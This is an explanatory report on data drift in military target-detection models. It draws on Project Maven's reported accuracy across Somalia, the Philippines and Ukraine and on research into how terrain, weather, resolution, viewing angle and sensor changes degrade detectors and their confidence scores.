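# Data drift in fielded military vision and targeting models

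## Target detection models and what drift means

Military computer-vision models find people, vehicles, ships and weapons in drone and satellite imagery. Intelligence analysts use them because sensors collect far more images than people can review, and operators use the results to plan and carry out missions, including strikes. A model is trained on example images, and it tends to lose accuracy when the images it processes in use differ from those examples because the terrain, weather, camera or enemy equipment has changed. This difference is called data drift. It is mainly a concern for fielded models, meaning those that military units use on real missions.

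### Project Maven

Most of what is public about drift in such models comes from one US program, Project Maven. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, created it with a memo in April 2017. It began with a staff of six, none of them an AI expert, according to Allen (2017). The Pentagon's outside advisers had recommended starting with a narrow problem that had plenty of data, where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. The team chose drone video, and in early December 2017 analysts supporting missions against the Islamic State group began to use its first algorithms.

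Companies supplied the detection models. Google's models ran in Afghanistan until its contract ended in 2019, according to Lawfare. Another firm then maintained them until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and the work stopped. At first, users saw the detections in the software they already used to watch drone footage. In 2018 Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, began working with Palantir, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and others on a dedicated display, and Palantir's prototype largely won out. It became the Maven Smart System, which shows detections and many other kinds of data on a map. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and a group of companies developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

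"Maven" now refers to both the detection models with their training data and the Palantir software that displays their output, and the same agency has not always controlled both. In April 2022 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, announced that the agency would take over Maven's labelled data, algorithms, testing and platform (Breaking Defense, 2022). Other parts went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the administration and oversight of the Maven Smart System moved from NGA to that office (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). It is less clear whether anything changes for NGA's own Maven. Katrina Manson, who wrote a 2026 book on the project, read the order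 as leaving it alone but meant to check (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026).

The office was also renamed the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It still supports the Maven Smart System, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Cameron Stanley heads the office, but the name of the Maven program's director under him is not public. Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm a name to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, and an anonymous source told her that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the post.

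The system is heavily used despite this uncertainty. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official told a conference the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Stanley said at the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. By contrast, the Pentagon chose the pilot project because its mistakes would do little harm.

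### From sensor to screen

Maven's first detection models worked on video from ScanEagle, Gray Eagle and Reaper drones, and a single drone produces many terabytes a day. Satellites supply two other kinds of image, electro-optical and synthetic-aperture radar. Electro-optical images are roughly photographs. Synthetic-aperture radar sends out radio pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud, but the result looks little like a photograph.

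Before the model runs, other software turns the raw signal into an image, corrects it, ties it to map coordinates and cuts it into pieces of a size the model accepts. A change in any of these steps, such as heavier video compression, alters the image even when nothing on the ground has changed.

The model then produces detections, each a marked spot in the image with a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of how likely the detection is to be correct. The scores are calibrated if detections scored 90% are right about 90% of the time. Display software usually hides detections below a chosen score. Lowering this cut-off shows more of the real objects but also more false detections.

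The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how one Maven tool, Broad Area Surveillance-Targeting, works. After a satellite passes over, one of many vision algorithms processes the image, and the detections appear in the Maven Smart System for the whole staff in real time. Detected objects include missile launch vehicles, towed artillery, radars and ships. Staff use the detections to decide which areas to watch more closely and to confirm or rule out suspected enemy activity.

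A user can then go from a detection to a strike in the same software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* summarises the Pentagon's public demonstrations, in which a user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike, and watches its effects. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in a CSET report on these systems.

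A human decision at the end of the chain is a better safeguard against incorrect detections than against missed ones. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) reports that the original plan for Maven was for the AI to make a first pass over the video, so that analysts could spend more of their time confirming what it had highlighted and less on finding things themselves. An analyst who works that way can reject an incorrect detection, but won't see a tank that the model failed to mark unless someone also looks at the unmarked images.

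### Training, testing and counting errors

Developers train a detection model on many images in which people have marked the tanks, rather than writing rules for what a tank looks like. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's output matches the marks. In an ordinary fielded model, the weights then stay fixed. For Maven's first training sets, people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. Allen explained that the team needed that many because the models had to work across a wide range of altitudes, viewing angles, image resolutions and object densities.

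The aim of this work is generalisation, which Ackerman, Barash and colleagues (2022) define in *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* as being right most of the time on unseen data of the same type as the training data. The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same type. In one of the textbook's exercises, a manufacturer claims that a self-driving car trained on Tokyo traffic can drive in large European cities because they are similar to Tokyo. Students have to identify which factors might invalidate the claim and what experiment would settle it.

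Developers usually test a detector on labelled images they kept out of training, but those images tend to come from the same flights, cameras and months as the training images. A high score is therefore good evidence of how the model will perform on similar footage, but weak evidence of how it will perform in a country that appears nowhere in the collection. General claims of quality need the same caution. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists, among the ways its Maven has helped military commands, improving its models' accuracy to "meet or exceed" human performance. That comparison applies to the images used to make it and may not hold for others.

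Scoring a model also requires ground truth, a record of what was actually there, based on trusted labels or independent observation. In a hypothetical test area with 100 real tanks and 100 inflatable decoys, a model marks 90 spots as tanks. According to ground truth, 80 of them are tanks and 10 are decoys, so the model has made 10 false detections and has 20 missed objects. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, is 80 out of 90, or about 89%. Recall, the share of real objects that the model detects, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. These models are statistical, so a single error doesn't show that a model is defective, and testers have to judge it on many examples together.

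### Three forms of drift

Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, use "drift" for any change in the data between training and deployment. They add that the literature does not agree on names for the subtypes, so it is safer to identify them by what changes. In this section, X is an image and Y is its correct label.

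The first possibility is a change in the distribution of input images, P(X). For example, a model trained on summer footage might be used after snow falls. The snow hides vehicle tracks, covers hulls and turns a dark background white. A person would still label a tank as a tank, but the model now receives images unlike any in its training set.

The mix of objects, P(Y), can change while each object looks the same as before. If the invented model, which marks 80% of tanks and 10% of decoys, is sent to a front where the enemy has put out 800 inflatable decoys around 100 tanks, it marks 80 tanks and 80 decoys. Recall is still 80%, but precision drops from 89% to 50%. Half the objects marked on the analyst's screen are now decoys, although the model marks the same share of tanks and of decoys as it did in the test.

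An extreme form of drift is the appearance of an object type that was missing from training altogether. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues simulated this by training a simple model on nine of the ten handwritten digits and then feeding it the tenth, to which it could only give one of the nine labels it had. Similarly, a detector with no category for a new type of launcher will either mark the launcher as something else or leave it unmarked. In some runs, the unfamiliar digit jumped at once to a quarter, a half or all of the incoming images, and in others its share rose by five percentage points at a time. Moving a drone unit to a new country resembles the sudden change, while a change of season resembles the gradual one.

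Lastly, P(Y | X), the probability of a label given the image, can change. Early in a battle, a tank-shaped object in a field is a target. A week later, many of the tanks in the same fields are burnt-out hulks, and some look much the same from above as they did when they were working, so the right answer for the same image has changed. Whether the old answer counts as an error depends on what the label was supposed to mean. A hulk is arguably still a "tank", but users may wrongly take that label to mean a tank worth a missile.

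Real cases combine these forms of drift. For example, when decoys become more common, the mix of objects changes, and a tank shape is also less likely to be a real tank.

Drift comes from changes in the data a model receives, although people often describe it as accuracy that wears away with use. The wording of some official material makes that description easy to believe. Defense testing slides from 2023, published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), refer to "drift in deployed AI models' behavior", though they correctly give the cause as real-world data that deviate from the training data. A model with fixed weights does not change with use, and if its unit retested it under the original test conditions, it would score about the same. Age is therefore a poor guide to whether a model still works well. A model can fail on its first day in a new country or still be sound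 after three years over the same stretch of desert. Some differences between images have no effect on what the model marks, so not every change in the data does damage. Without labels from the field, a unit cannot measure accuracy there directly, so it may have drift without any figure that shows it.

### Attacks, stale databases and updates

Several other failures look like drift to an analyst, including deliberate attacks on the model. Allen warned in 2017 of image changes too slight for the human eye that reliably fool vision systems, and of enemies who "poison" a training set by tampering with it. Both methods exploit the model itself, whereas drift caused by snow, for example, is unintentional. Decoys and camouflage fall somewhere between. The enemy means to deceive, but an inflatable tank is also meant to fool people, and it affects the model by changing what is in the scene, so for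 practical purposes it belongs with drift.

A stale target database is a separate problem from model drift. If a list still records a building as a barracks years after the army left, a strike on that building may be a terrible mistake, but a vision model may not have been involved, and retraining one would not correct the list. The two problems are easy to confuse in software like the Maven Smart System, which shows detections and stored records on the same map.

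The last case is a model that changes because its developers replace it. A new version may detect ships better and trucks worse, and the analyst may notice only that the system has started missing trucks. Unlike drift, which is a change in the images, an update can alter the output even when the images stay the same. Both can happen together, as when a unit moves to a new region and receives an update on arrival. Running the old and new versions on the same images isolates the effect of the update, because any difference in output must come from the model.

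## How terrain, weather and sensors lower a detector's accuracy

A detection model identifies objects from pixel values alone. During training it learns whatever patterns in those values go along with the label "tank", and some of those patterns come from the ground, the light or the camera. When the ground, light or camera changes, a pattern the model relies on may disappear, causing it to miss tanks, or may appear where there is no tank, causing a false detection.

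### Background

In a satellite image with 0.3 m pixels, a tank covers about 200 pixels, and the ground fills nearly all the rest. If every tank in the training images stands on sand, pale, even ground is almost as good a clue as the tank itself, and training does not penalize the model for using it. Over jungle that clue disappears. Over snow the ground is pale again, but rocks and bushes stand out as dark shapes, much as vehicles did on sand. Accounts of Maven in jungle and snow describe changes of this kind.

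A network can learn to identify vehicles in radar images from the ground around them. In the late 1990s the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicle types. Current networks name the vehicle correctly in about 99% of its test images. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle and the rest of the middle of every image, then trained and tested a network on the remaining frame of ground, 16 pixels wide. The network still gave the right vehicle type 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Training and test images of a given vehicle evidently share ground with a recognisable radar texture, a problem researchers first pointed out in 2004.

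A shortcut like this does no harm while the ground stays the same, and it doesn't show up in test scores. Shaya exposed it by changing the ground, using a larger set of radar images that *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced, with 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. A network trained on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, scored 96.8% on new images of those scenes but 22.8% on images from a factory, a city and woodland. A network given only the vehicle, with everything around it blanked out, scored 30.8% in the new scenes, so the familiar ground had become a source of error. But the vehicle-only network had scored 94.7% in the training scenes, so most of the loss has some other cause. Walls and trees probably account for part of it, because they block some of the radar signal and add echoes of their own, which also changes the vehicle's pixels.

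Pretraining on more radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It correctly identified 79.2% of the MSTAR vehicles with the vehicle blanked out, more than the first network did, but only 16.8% in the new scenes. In the original benchmark, the two kinds of network rank in the opposite order in new scenes, so the comparison between them is unreliable, but both do badly in both studies.

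In these radar tests, a model names a vehicle in an image already cropped around it. A detector also has to find the object, and detectors lose accuracy between regions in ordinary satellite photographs too. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025) sorts a public collection of images with 0.3 m pixels into tropical, arid and temperate zones, and compares six detectors' scores on familiar and unfamiliar zones. The score is average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence cut-offs. Scores were 36–49% lower when the tropical zone was unfamiliar and 41–56% lower when the temperate zone was. The drop for the arid zone was only 7–25%, perhaps partly because it had about a third as many labelled objects as the others, so the detectors trained on it gave a lower baseline. Even in familiar zones,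 scores were at most 13.1 out of 100, because the measure is strict and the task covered 16 object types. Training on two zones instead of one raised the score on the third in all 18 comparisons.

A detector can lose accuracy even when the change of region is not dramatic. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) reports a test of four vehicle detectors on aerial photographs of Utah. Detectors trained on Utah images scored at least 25.7% higher than the same designs trained on images of Selwyn, New Zealand. In both places, the objects were civilian vehicles such as cars and pickup trucks.

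Detectors can do poorly even on types of scene that are common in their training data. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, a study by Carnegie Mellon University and the Army Research Laboratory, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained three detector designs on each of three collections of aerial photographs, then tested the nine resulting detectors on 5,453 artificial images of nine scene types. All nine scored lower on urban scenes than they did overall, while seven did so on industrial scenes and two on desert. The researchers say one of the training collections has too many sunny urban scenes, so rarity in training can't fully explain the low urban scores. Cities are probably harder in themselves, since they contain many more car-sized rectangles.

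Military users often have the least training data for the places they are sent to. For instance, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) note in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions* that satellite images of Africa and Oceania are scarce.

### Weather and light

Haze, smoke and dust reduce contrast in a way that a simple formula captures. If J is the brightness of a point in clear air, A the brightness of the hazy air itself, and t the share of light that gets through, the camera records

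I = J × t + A × (1 − t).

Suppose a tank has brightness 0.3 and the field around it 0.5, a difference of 0.2 in clear air. If a quarter of the light gets through, the difference shrinks to 0.05. The tank's edges are then a quarter as strong, and a model that responds to strong edges may no longer respond to them.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, used this formula to test three detectors that look for people in drone images, for search and rescue. They applied nine simulated conditions at three strengths each to two public image sets, and fixed each detector's confidence cut-off on clear images beforehand, as a unit would before a mission. In clear images the detectors found roughly 75–89% of the people. This share, called recall, fell to 15–41% under the heaviest smoke, which lets through about a quarter of the light, and to 5–16% under the heaviest dust. The smoky and dusty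 images had almost the same overall contrast, so contrast alone would be a poor guide to how much accuracy a detector has lost. The simulated dust was browner and grainier than the smoke, but the researchers did not test which of these differences mattered.

Sun glint on water caused false detections as well as missed objects. In one of the two image sets, the heaviest glare cut one detector's recall from 88% to 63% and raised its false detections from 33 to 655. Its precision fell from 97% to 51%. Analysts would notice this failure quickly because false marks would fill the screen, whereas a failure that consists mainly of missed objects adds no marks to alert them.

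In dim light the camera collects fewer photons, and the random variation in their number becomes larger relative to the signal. The ratio of signal to this noise falls with the square root of the light, so at 4.5% of normal light it drops to about a fifth. At that level, the darkest tested and about as dark as a dim dusk, none of the three detectors found anyone in either image set. At a third of normal light, results varied widely by detector design. On the high-altitude image set, one detector still found 45% of the people and another found none, so the images still contained enough information for a suitable detector to find some of them.

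Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran one of the detectors on 300 real dusk and night images from a different drone collection, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. Darkness may not account for the whole failure, because these images showed lit city scenes, unlike the training images, and they did not test the detector on daytime images of the same places.

Training only on clear images leaves a detector badly prepared for mixed weather. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025), a study with authors from West Point and the Defense Department, trained six detectors on simulated drone images of a city. One trained on clear weather, and the other five each trained mainly on one kind of bad weather. The study then tested all six on three sets of images that combined rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. The clear-weather detector's F1 score, which combines precision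 and recall, was 0.68 on clear images but 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41 on the mixed sets. The other five scored 0.48–0.57 on two of the mixed sets and about 0.32 on the hardest one. Their training images also contained the other kinds of weather at low strength, which may be why a detector trained mainly on rain coped better with dust too.

Existing rankings of how much each kind of weather lowers accuracy transfer poorly. For detectors that look for drones, *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) found that snow lowered accuracy most, followed by fog, rain, rain with fog, and leaves, and the order held across several versions of the detector. Adding rain to fog can hardly make it easier to see through, so the ranking probably depends on how strong the researchers made each condition. Spray or dirt on the lens stays in the same part of the frame while the ground moves past, so the model may repeatedly miss objects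 there and work normally elsewhere.

### Distance and resolution

A vehicle 6 m long and 3 m wide covers about 200 pixels (20 by 10) when each pixel spans 0.3 m of ground, but only 18 (6 by 3) when each spans 1 m. At the finer resolution, a model may be able to use the shape of the turret, which is six or seven pixels across. At the coarser one, the turret is only about two pixels across and differs slightly from its surroundings. Enlarging the image doesn't restore the lost detail, so the vehicle remains a small rectangle much like a shed or a shipping container.

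Objects in overhead images are often small. *TOGBench* (2026) measured the objects in 500 aerial scenes of 800 by 800 pixels, taking the square root of each object's area as its size. The median vehicle size was about 10 pixels, and 91% of vehicles were under 16 pixels. Many detectors make their finest predictions on a grid of cells 8 pixels wide, so a 6-pixel vehicle is smaller than one cell. A model trained on images from low-flying drones can therefore fail when the drone climbs, even if the terrain, weather and vehicles stay the same.

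*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors that accept any category name as text. Their cumulative F1 score declined sharply when the test reached image sets with extreme differences in object size. Those sets were also more crowded, so the size differences explain only part of the decline.

Resolution also changes how much other conditions lower accuracy. In the search-and-rescue tests, the strongest simulated camera shake smeared the image across 100 pixels in the large high-altitude frames and 16 pixels in the small low-altitude ones. Most people were 32 to 96 pixels in size in both sets. The detectors found almost nobody in the high-altitude frames and 33–48% of the people in the low-altitude ones. A claim that a model "tolerates blur" therefore means little unless it gives the sizes of the blur and the target in pixels.

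### Viewing angle

A missile launcher looks like a long tube on a row of wheels from the side, but like a narrow rectangle from directly above, where the wheels are hidden. A model trained on one view has no information about the other because it learned from flat images rather than the three-dimensional object.

Radar images depend even more on the viewing angle. Their brightest points are echoes from edges and corners that face the antenna, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change of angle can alter which of these dominate. The angle also changes the shadow behind the vehicle. On flat ground, the shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the radar looks. A vehicle 3 m high casts a shadow about 11 m long at a depression angle of 15° and under 2 m long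 at 60°.

The MSTAR images served as the standard test of angle changes for more than two decades. In the basic test, researchers train a model on images taken at 17° and test it at 15°. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes harder versions, which keep the 17° training angle but test three or four vehicle types at up to 45°. According to *ATRNet-STAR*, many methods have reached peak performance on the MSTAR tests, including those with changed angles. These scores are hard to interpret because, as Shaya's result with the blanked-out vehicles showed, a model can use the ground in the image, not just the vehicle.

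The newer benchmark changes one condition at a time. The table shows its results for two models: ConvNeXt, which classifies a vehicle in a cropped image, and Faster R-CNN, which must also locate the vehicle.

| Condition that differs from training | ConvNeXt: vehicles named correctly (%) | Faster R-CNN: average precision (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 88.3 |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4 | 72.9 |
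| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 83.1 | 58.3 |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30° | 63.2 | 50.1 |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 45° | 45.1 | 27.7 |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 60° | 21.3 | 6.4 |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Scene, from simple to cluttered | 16.5 | 35.5 |

Part of the loss in these tests may come from smaller training sets, because the 15° set has about 24,000 images and the full mixed set has 68,000. Shaya removed this difference by giving every network the same number of images, 230 for each vehicle type, and varying only the angles. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over two or three angles gave no improvement, since each angle then had fewer images. The result might differ with much more data for every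 angle, which Shaya did not test.

In practice, a training set is more likely to cover some vehicles well and have gaps for others. Shaya simulated this by training on 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60° depression angles, and on ten others at 15° only. When the training set had no 60° images of any type, accuracy at 60° was 22.4%. When it included 60° images of the 30 types, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%, and the network mislabeled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30. The network had apparently learned to treat the appearance of a 60° image as evidence that the vehicle was one of those 30 types.

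This is a problem for military users, who can photograph their own trucks from any angle but have few pictures of an enemy's rare launchers. The network correctly identified the 30 well-covered types 68.6% of the time at the same angle, so a user who tested it only on common vehicles would not discover its weakness on rare ones.

### Cameras, infrared and radar

Two cameras can produce different images of the same scene. Before an image reaches the model, the camera's software has usually corrected its colours, sharpened it, removed noise and adjusted its brightness curve, and each manufacturer does this differently. In *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of this software by running 1,488 raw measurements from microscopes and a drone camera through twelve versions of the processing, which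 produced 17,856 images. They argue that testing robustness by adding noise to finished images may produce pictures that no real camera would take.

A new lens or a firmware update can thus cause drift without any change in the mission. The radar results in the table suggest that modest changes to a sensor can be less damaging than a new angle or scene. ConvNeXt lost less than 8 points with a different frequency band and 13 with a different polarisation, compared with 75 or more for the largest changes of angle and scene. Faster R-CNN lost 30 points when the polarisation changed, so the effect of a sensor change also depends on the model.

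Switching from one type of sensor to another is a much larger change. A visible-light camera records reflected light, so paint, shadow and the colour of the ground matter. A thermal infrared camera records heat, so a tank that has just been driven may stand out against a cold field but be hard to distinguish from warm rocks after hours in the sun. In radar images, metal corners appear as bright points that bear little resemblance to the vehicle's outline. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* cautions that features learned from ordinary photographs may not capture how objects scatter radar waves. A model trained on one type of sensor generally needs training images from the other before it can be relied on there.

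### Altered targets

Vehicles also change during a war. Crews weld cages over turrets, hang extra armour on hulls and cover vehicles with nets and branches. A cage hides the turret's round outline from above, and a net breaks up the straight edges of the hull. A damaged tank may have lost its turret. In radar images, added metal plates create new bright points and can hide old ones. An enemy can also adjust camouflage and decoys, unlike snow or haze, after learning what a model misses or marks by mistake.

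There is less controlled evidence on altered targets than on weather or viewing angle. In one MSTAR test, the training and test images show different versions of two vehicles, the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. *ATRNet-STAR* reports that methods have reached peak performance on this test, among others. The high scores suggest that models can tolerate modest differences between versions of the same vehicle, though the ground shared by the training and test images may have helped. Neither version of the T-72 had the improvised armour seen in a current war, so the test provides little evidence about how models handle a tank under a home-made metal roof.

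### The mix of conditions

A single accuracy figure is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. For illustration, suppose a model is right 60% of the time over clear ground and 30% of the time in snow. In autumn a unit collects 95% of its images over clear ground and 5% over snow, and the overall accuracy is

0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 30% = 58.5%.

In winter the mix is 20% clear ground and 80% snow:

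0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 30% = 36%.

The model has not changed, and neither has its accuracy on either kind of ground. The whole drop comes from the weights.

The autumn figure would also have been a poor warning of failure in snow. If the model had failed completely in snow, its overall accuracy in autumn would still have been 57%, only 1.5 points lower. A large test set with the same mix of conditions does not help, because the rare condition still has little effect on the total. In actual results from one image set in the search-and-rescue tests, the same detector found 86% of the people in the heaviest rain and none in the darkest images, so an average of the two would not describe its performance in either condition.

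A unit can predict its detector's accuracy by averaging the accuracy measured in each condition, weighted by how often the unit operates in that condition. The method fails when the unit enters an untested condition, because the detector's accuracy there is unknown.

### Why confidence can stay high

A model's confidence score often doesn't fall when its accuracy does, partly because of how the model calculates the score. Many models give each possible label a raw score and then convert the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%. The conversion depends only on the differences between the raw scores. If a familiar launcher gets raw scores of 9 for "launcher", 6 for "truck" and 5 for "background", the standard formula gives "launcher" a confidence of about 94%. An unfamiliar object that matches every label poorly, with raw scores of 1, −2 and −3 for the same labels, also gets 94%. The confidence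 score measures how much better "launcher" fits than the alternatives, not whether any label fits well.

Other models score each label separately, which avoids this problem. But training still pushes the scores of correct labels towards 100% on the training images, and ordinary training includes no examples that teach the model to give low scores to unfamiliar images.

Developers can calibrate a model by rescaling its scores to match its accuracy on labelled images. The correction holds for conditions like those in the images. Extra decoys can undo it, because a decoy that resembles a tank still gets the same score, but a much smaller share of the detections with that score are tanks.

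Moore (2023) warned in *Adaptability of Computer Vision at the Tactical Edge*, a concept paper from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that even slight changes in the environment may leave military vision models both inaccurate and miscalibrated. Moore added that most units near the front did not measure their models' uncertainty. The paper reports no experiments, but the search-and-rescue tests provide one case. The detector that made 655 false detections under glare had a seemingly strict cut-off of 0.96 out of 1, so every one of those errors scored above 0.96.

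Shaya also describes the misnamed radar vehicles as confident errors. However, that experiment counted the names the network gave and did not report its scores, so it does not show how confident the network was in the wrong names. Missed objects are a separate difficulty, because an object the model did not mark has no score on the screen.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, reports an experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021, when he was the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. An experimental target-recognition program, not a fielded model, performed well on data from a sensor that was searching for one surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. It then received data from another sensor that was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead.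 Simpson put its accuracy on the second set of data at "maybe about 25 percent", although the program estimated that it was right 90% of the time. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

Simpson did not think the Air Force should stop developing such systems. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that this brittleness appears when the training data contain too many images of one kind and too few from other angles, distances or conditions. Makers of self-driving cars can film more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are much harder to get.

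The figures come from a general's spoken remarks, and the article doesn't give the number of images, the accuracy under the original conditions or a definition of "accurate". They illustrate miscalibration well but are a weak measurement of it. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", which goes further than Simpson's account of a test with data from a second sensor.

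Simpson's account also doesn't show which change lowered accuracy, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. The change in angle alone could have caused the drop. In the *ATRNet-STAR* tests, a radar model trained only on images taken at 15° correctly identified 21% of vehicles at 60°.

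## What was reported of Project Maven, region by region

The Pentagon has said little in public about how accurate Maven's models are. The project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests since soon after the 2018 protests at Google, and its budget is classified, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from a few early press reports, Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, and her interviews about it. The figures cover 2017 to 2022, and companies have since replaced or retrained the models they describe.

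### The first trials, December 2017

The earliest figures appeared in Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). At an undisclosed site in the Middle East, Maven's software identified people, cars and types of building in video from a small ScanEagle drone. It was correct about 60% of the time a few days into the trials, and about 80% of the time just over a week in, after a handful of on-site software updates.

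This could be an early case of drift and quick repair, in which a model did badly on unfamiliar footage and improved once its developers adjusted it. But the updates may just as well have fixed ordinary faults, such as a badly chosen confidence cut-off, and some of the gain may have come from easier footage in the second week. The categories were also broad. Telling a car from a building is much easier than telling one missile launcher from another, so the 80% figure doesn't show how well Maven did on the harder work it took on later.

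The 80% figure was reported more widely than the 60%. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, an article in the intelligence trade publication Trajectory Magazine, gave only the 80%. It also reported that the team had already linked the algorithm to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that calculates an object's coordinates and shows it on a map. Even in these trials, then, a false detection could appear on a map as an object's position.

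### Somalia and Afghanistan

By Manson's account, Maven's algorithms also reached Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces worked. In Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), a podcast interview, she said Somalia was chosen because someone on the team knew a commander there and because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (2026), an excerpt from her book, Manson writes that Colonel Cukor pushed the military to use "minimally tested systems in hot wars" because he thought that only use in the field would improve them.

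The first algorithms worked badly. They fitted poorly into older military software, and they assessed each video frame separately, so the boxes they drew flickered. If a model finds a person in 70% of the frames of a 30-frame-per-second video, the box around that person vanishes from about nine frames every second. The algorithms also marked nearly everything in view. Analysts soon stopped using them, but later resumed with help from a contractor who understood their work. During a live raid, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. But Kraus, citing the book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were incorrect. That puts precision below 50%, but it doesn't measure how many people and vehicles the models missed. Manson told Hendrix that the technology remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

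It isn't clear that drift had much to do with this. The journalist Namir Shabibi, writing for the monitoring group Airwars, states that Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia itself. If so, the footage at Baledogle should have been fairly similar to the training data, and the errors came from a weak model or clumsy software. But when an interviewer for The Wire China told Manson that much of the early training video came from the Middle East, she did not correct him. She did say that the team's first stock of footage, old material kept in cupboards, was useless and would not work with current systems. Some of the early labels were no better, because the service members who volunteered to label images were inconsistent and occasionally wrote expletives on them instead. A model trained on such labels could fail anywhere, including in the region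 its training footage came from.

In 2018 the project spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Kraus's review gives no error rate for Afghanistan and describes many potential users there and elsewhere as reluctant. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Manson said that the models began to pick up people in the video whom human screeners had not noticed. Models that make a few such detections can also make many false ones, as they had in Somalia.

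In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven was not involved. A member of the team later wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. That could be true only if a model had been accurate enough to change the crew's minds, and the public record for Afghanistan contains no evidence of such a model.

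### The Philippines and Ukraine

One of the clearest cases of drift comes from the Philippines. Manson told The Wire China that once the algorithms had become good enough in desert conditions, they went to the Philippines and "the capabilities completely collapsed", to an accuracy of 30% or lower. The background there was largely green and the objects were different. She gave no date, though her account places it before the war in Ukraine, and she did not say which objects the models were meant to detect.

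Since the background and the objects changed together, the figure doesn't separate their effects. The jungle alone could have hurt performance a lot. In satellite tests by Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, an unfamiliar climate zone by itself lowered a detector's score by up to 56%.

In February 2022 the US European Command, reinforced by people from the 18th Airborne Corps, set up a targeting cell to support Ukraine. Manson told Bateman that the cell's models had not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. Maven had previously been used against the Islamic State, al-Shabaab and the Taliban, which had few or no tanks, so the models had little exposure to the most important target in the new war. What Manson calls detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

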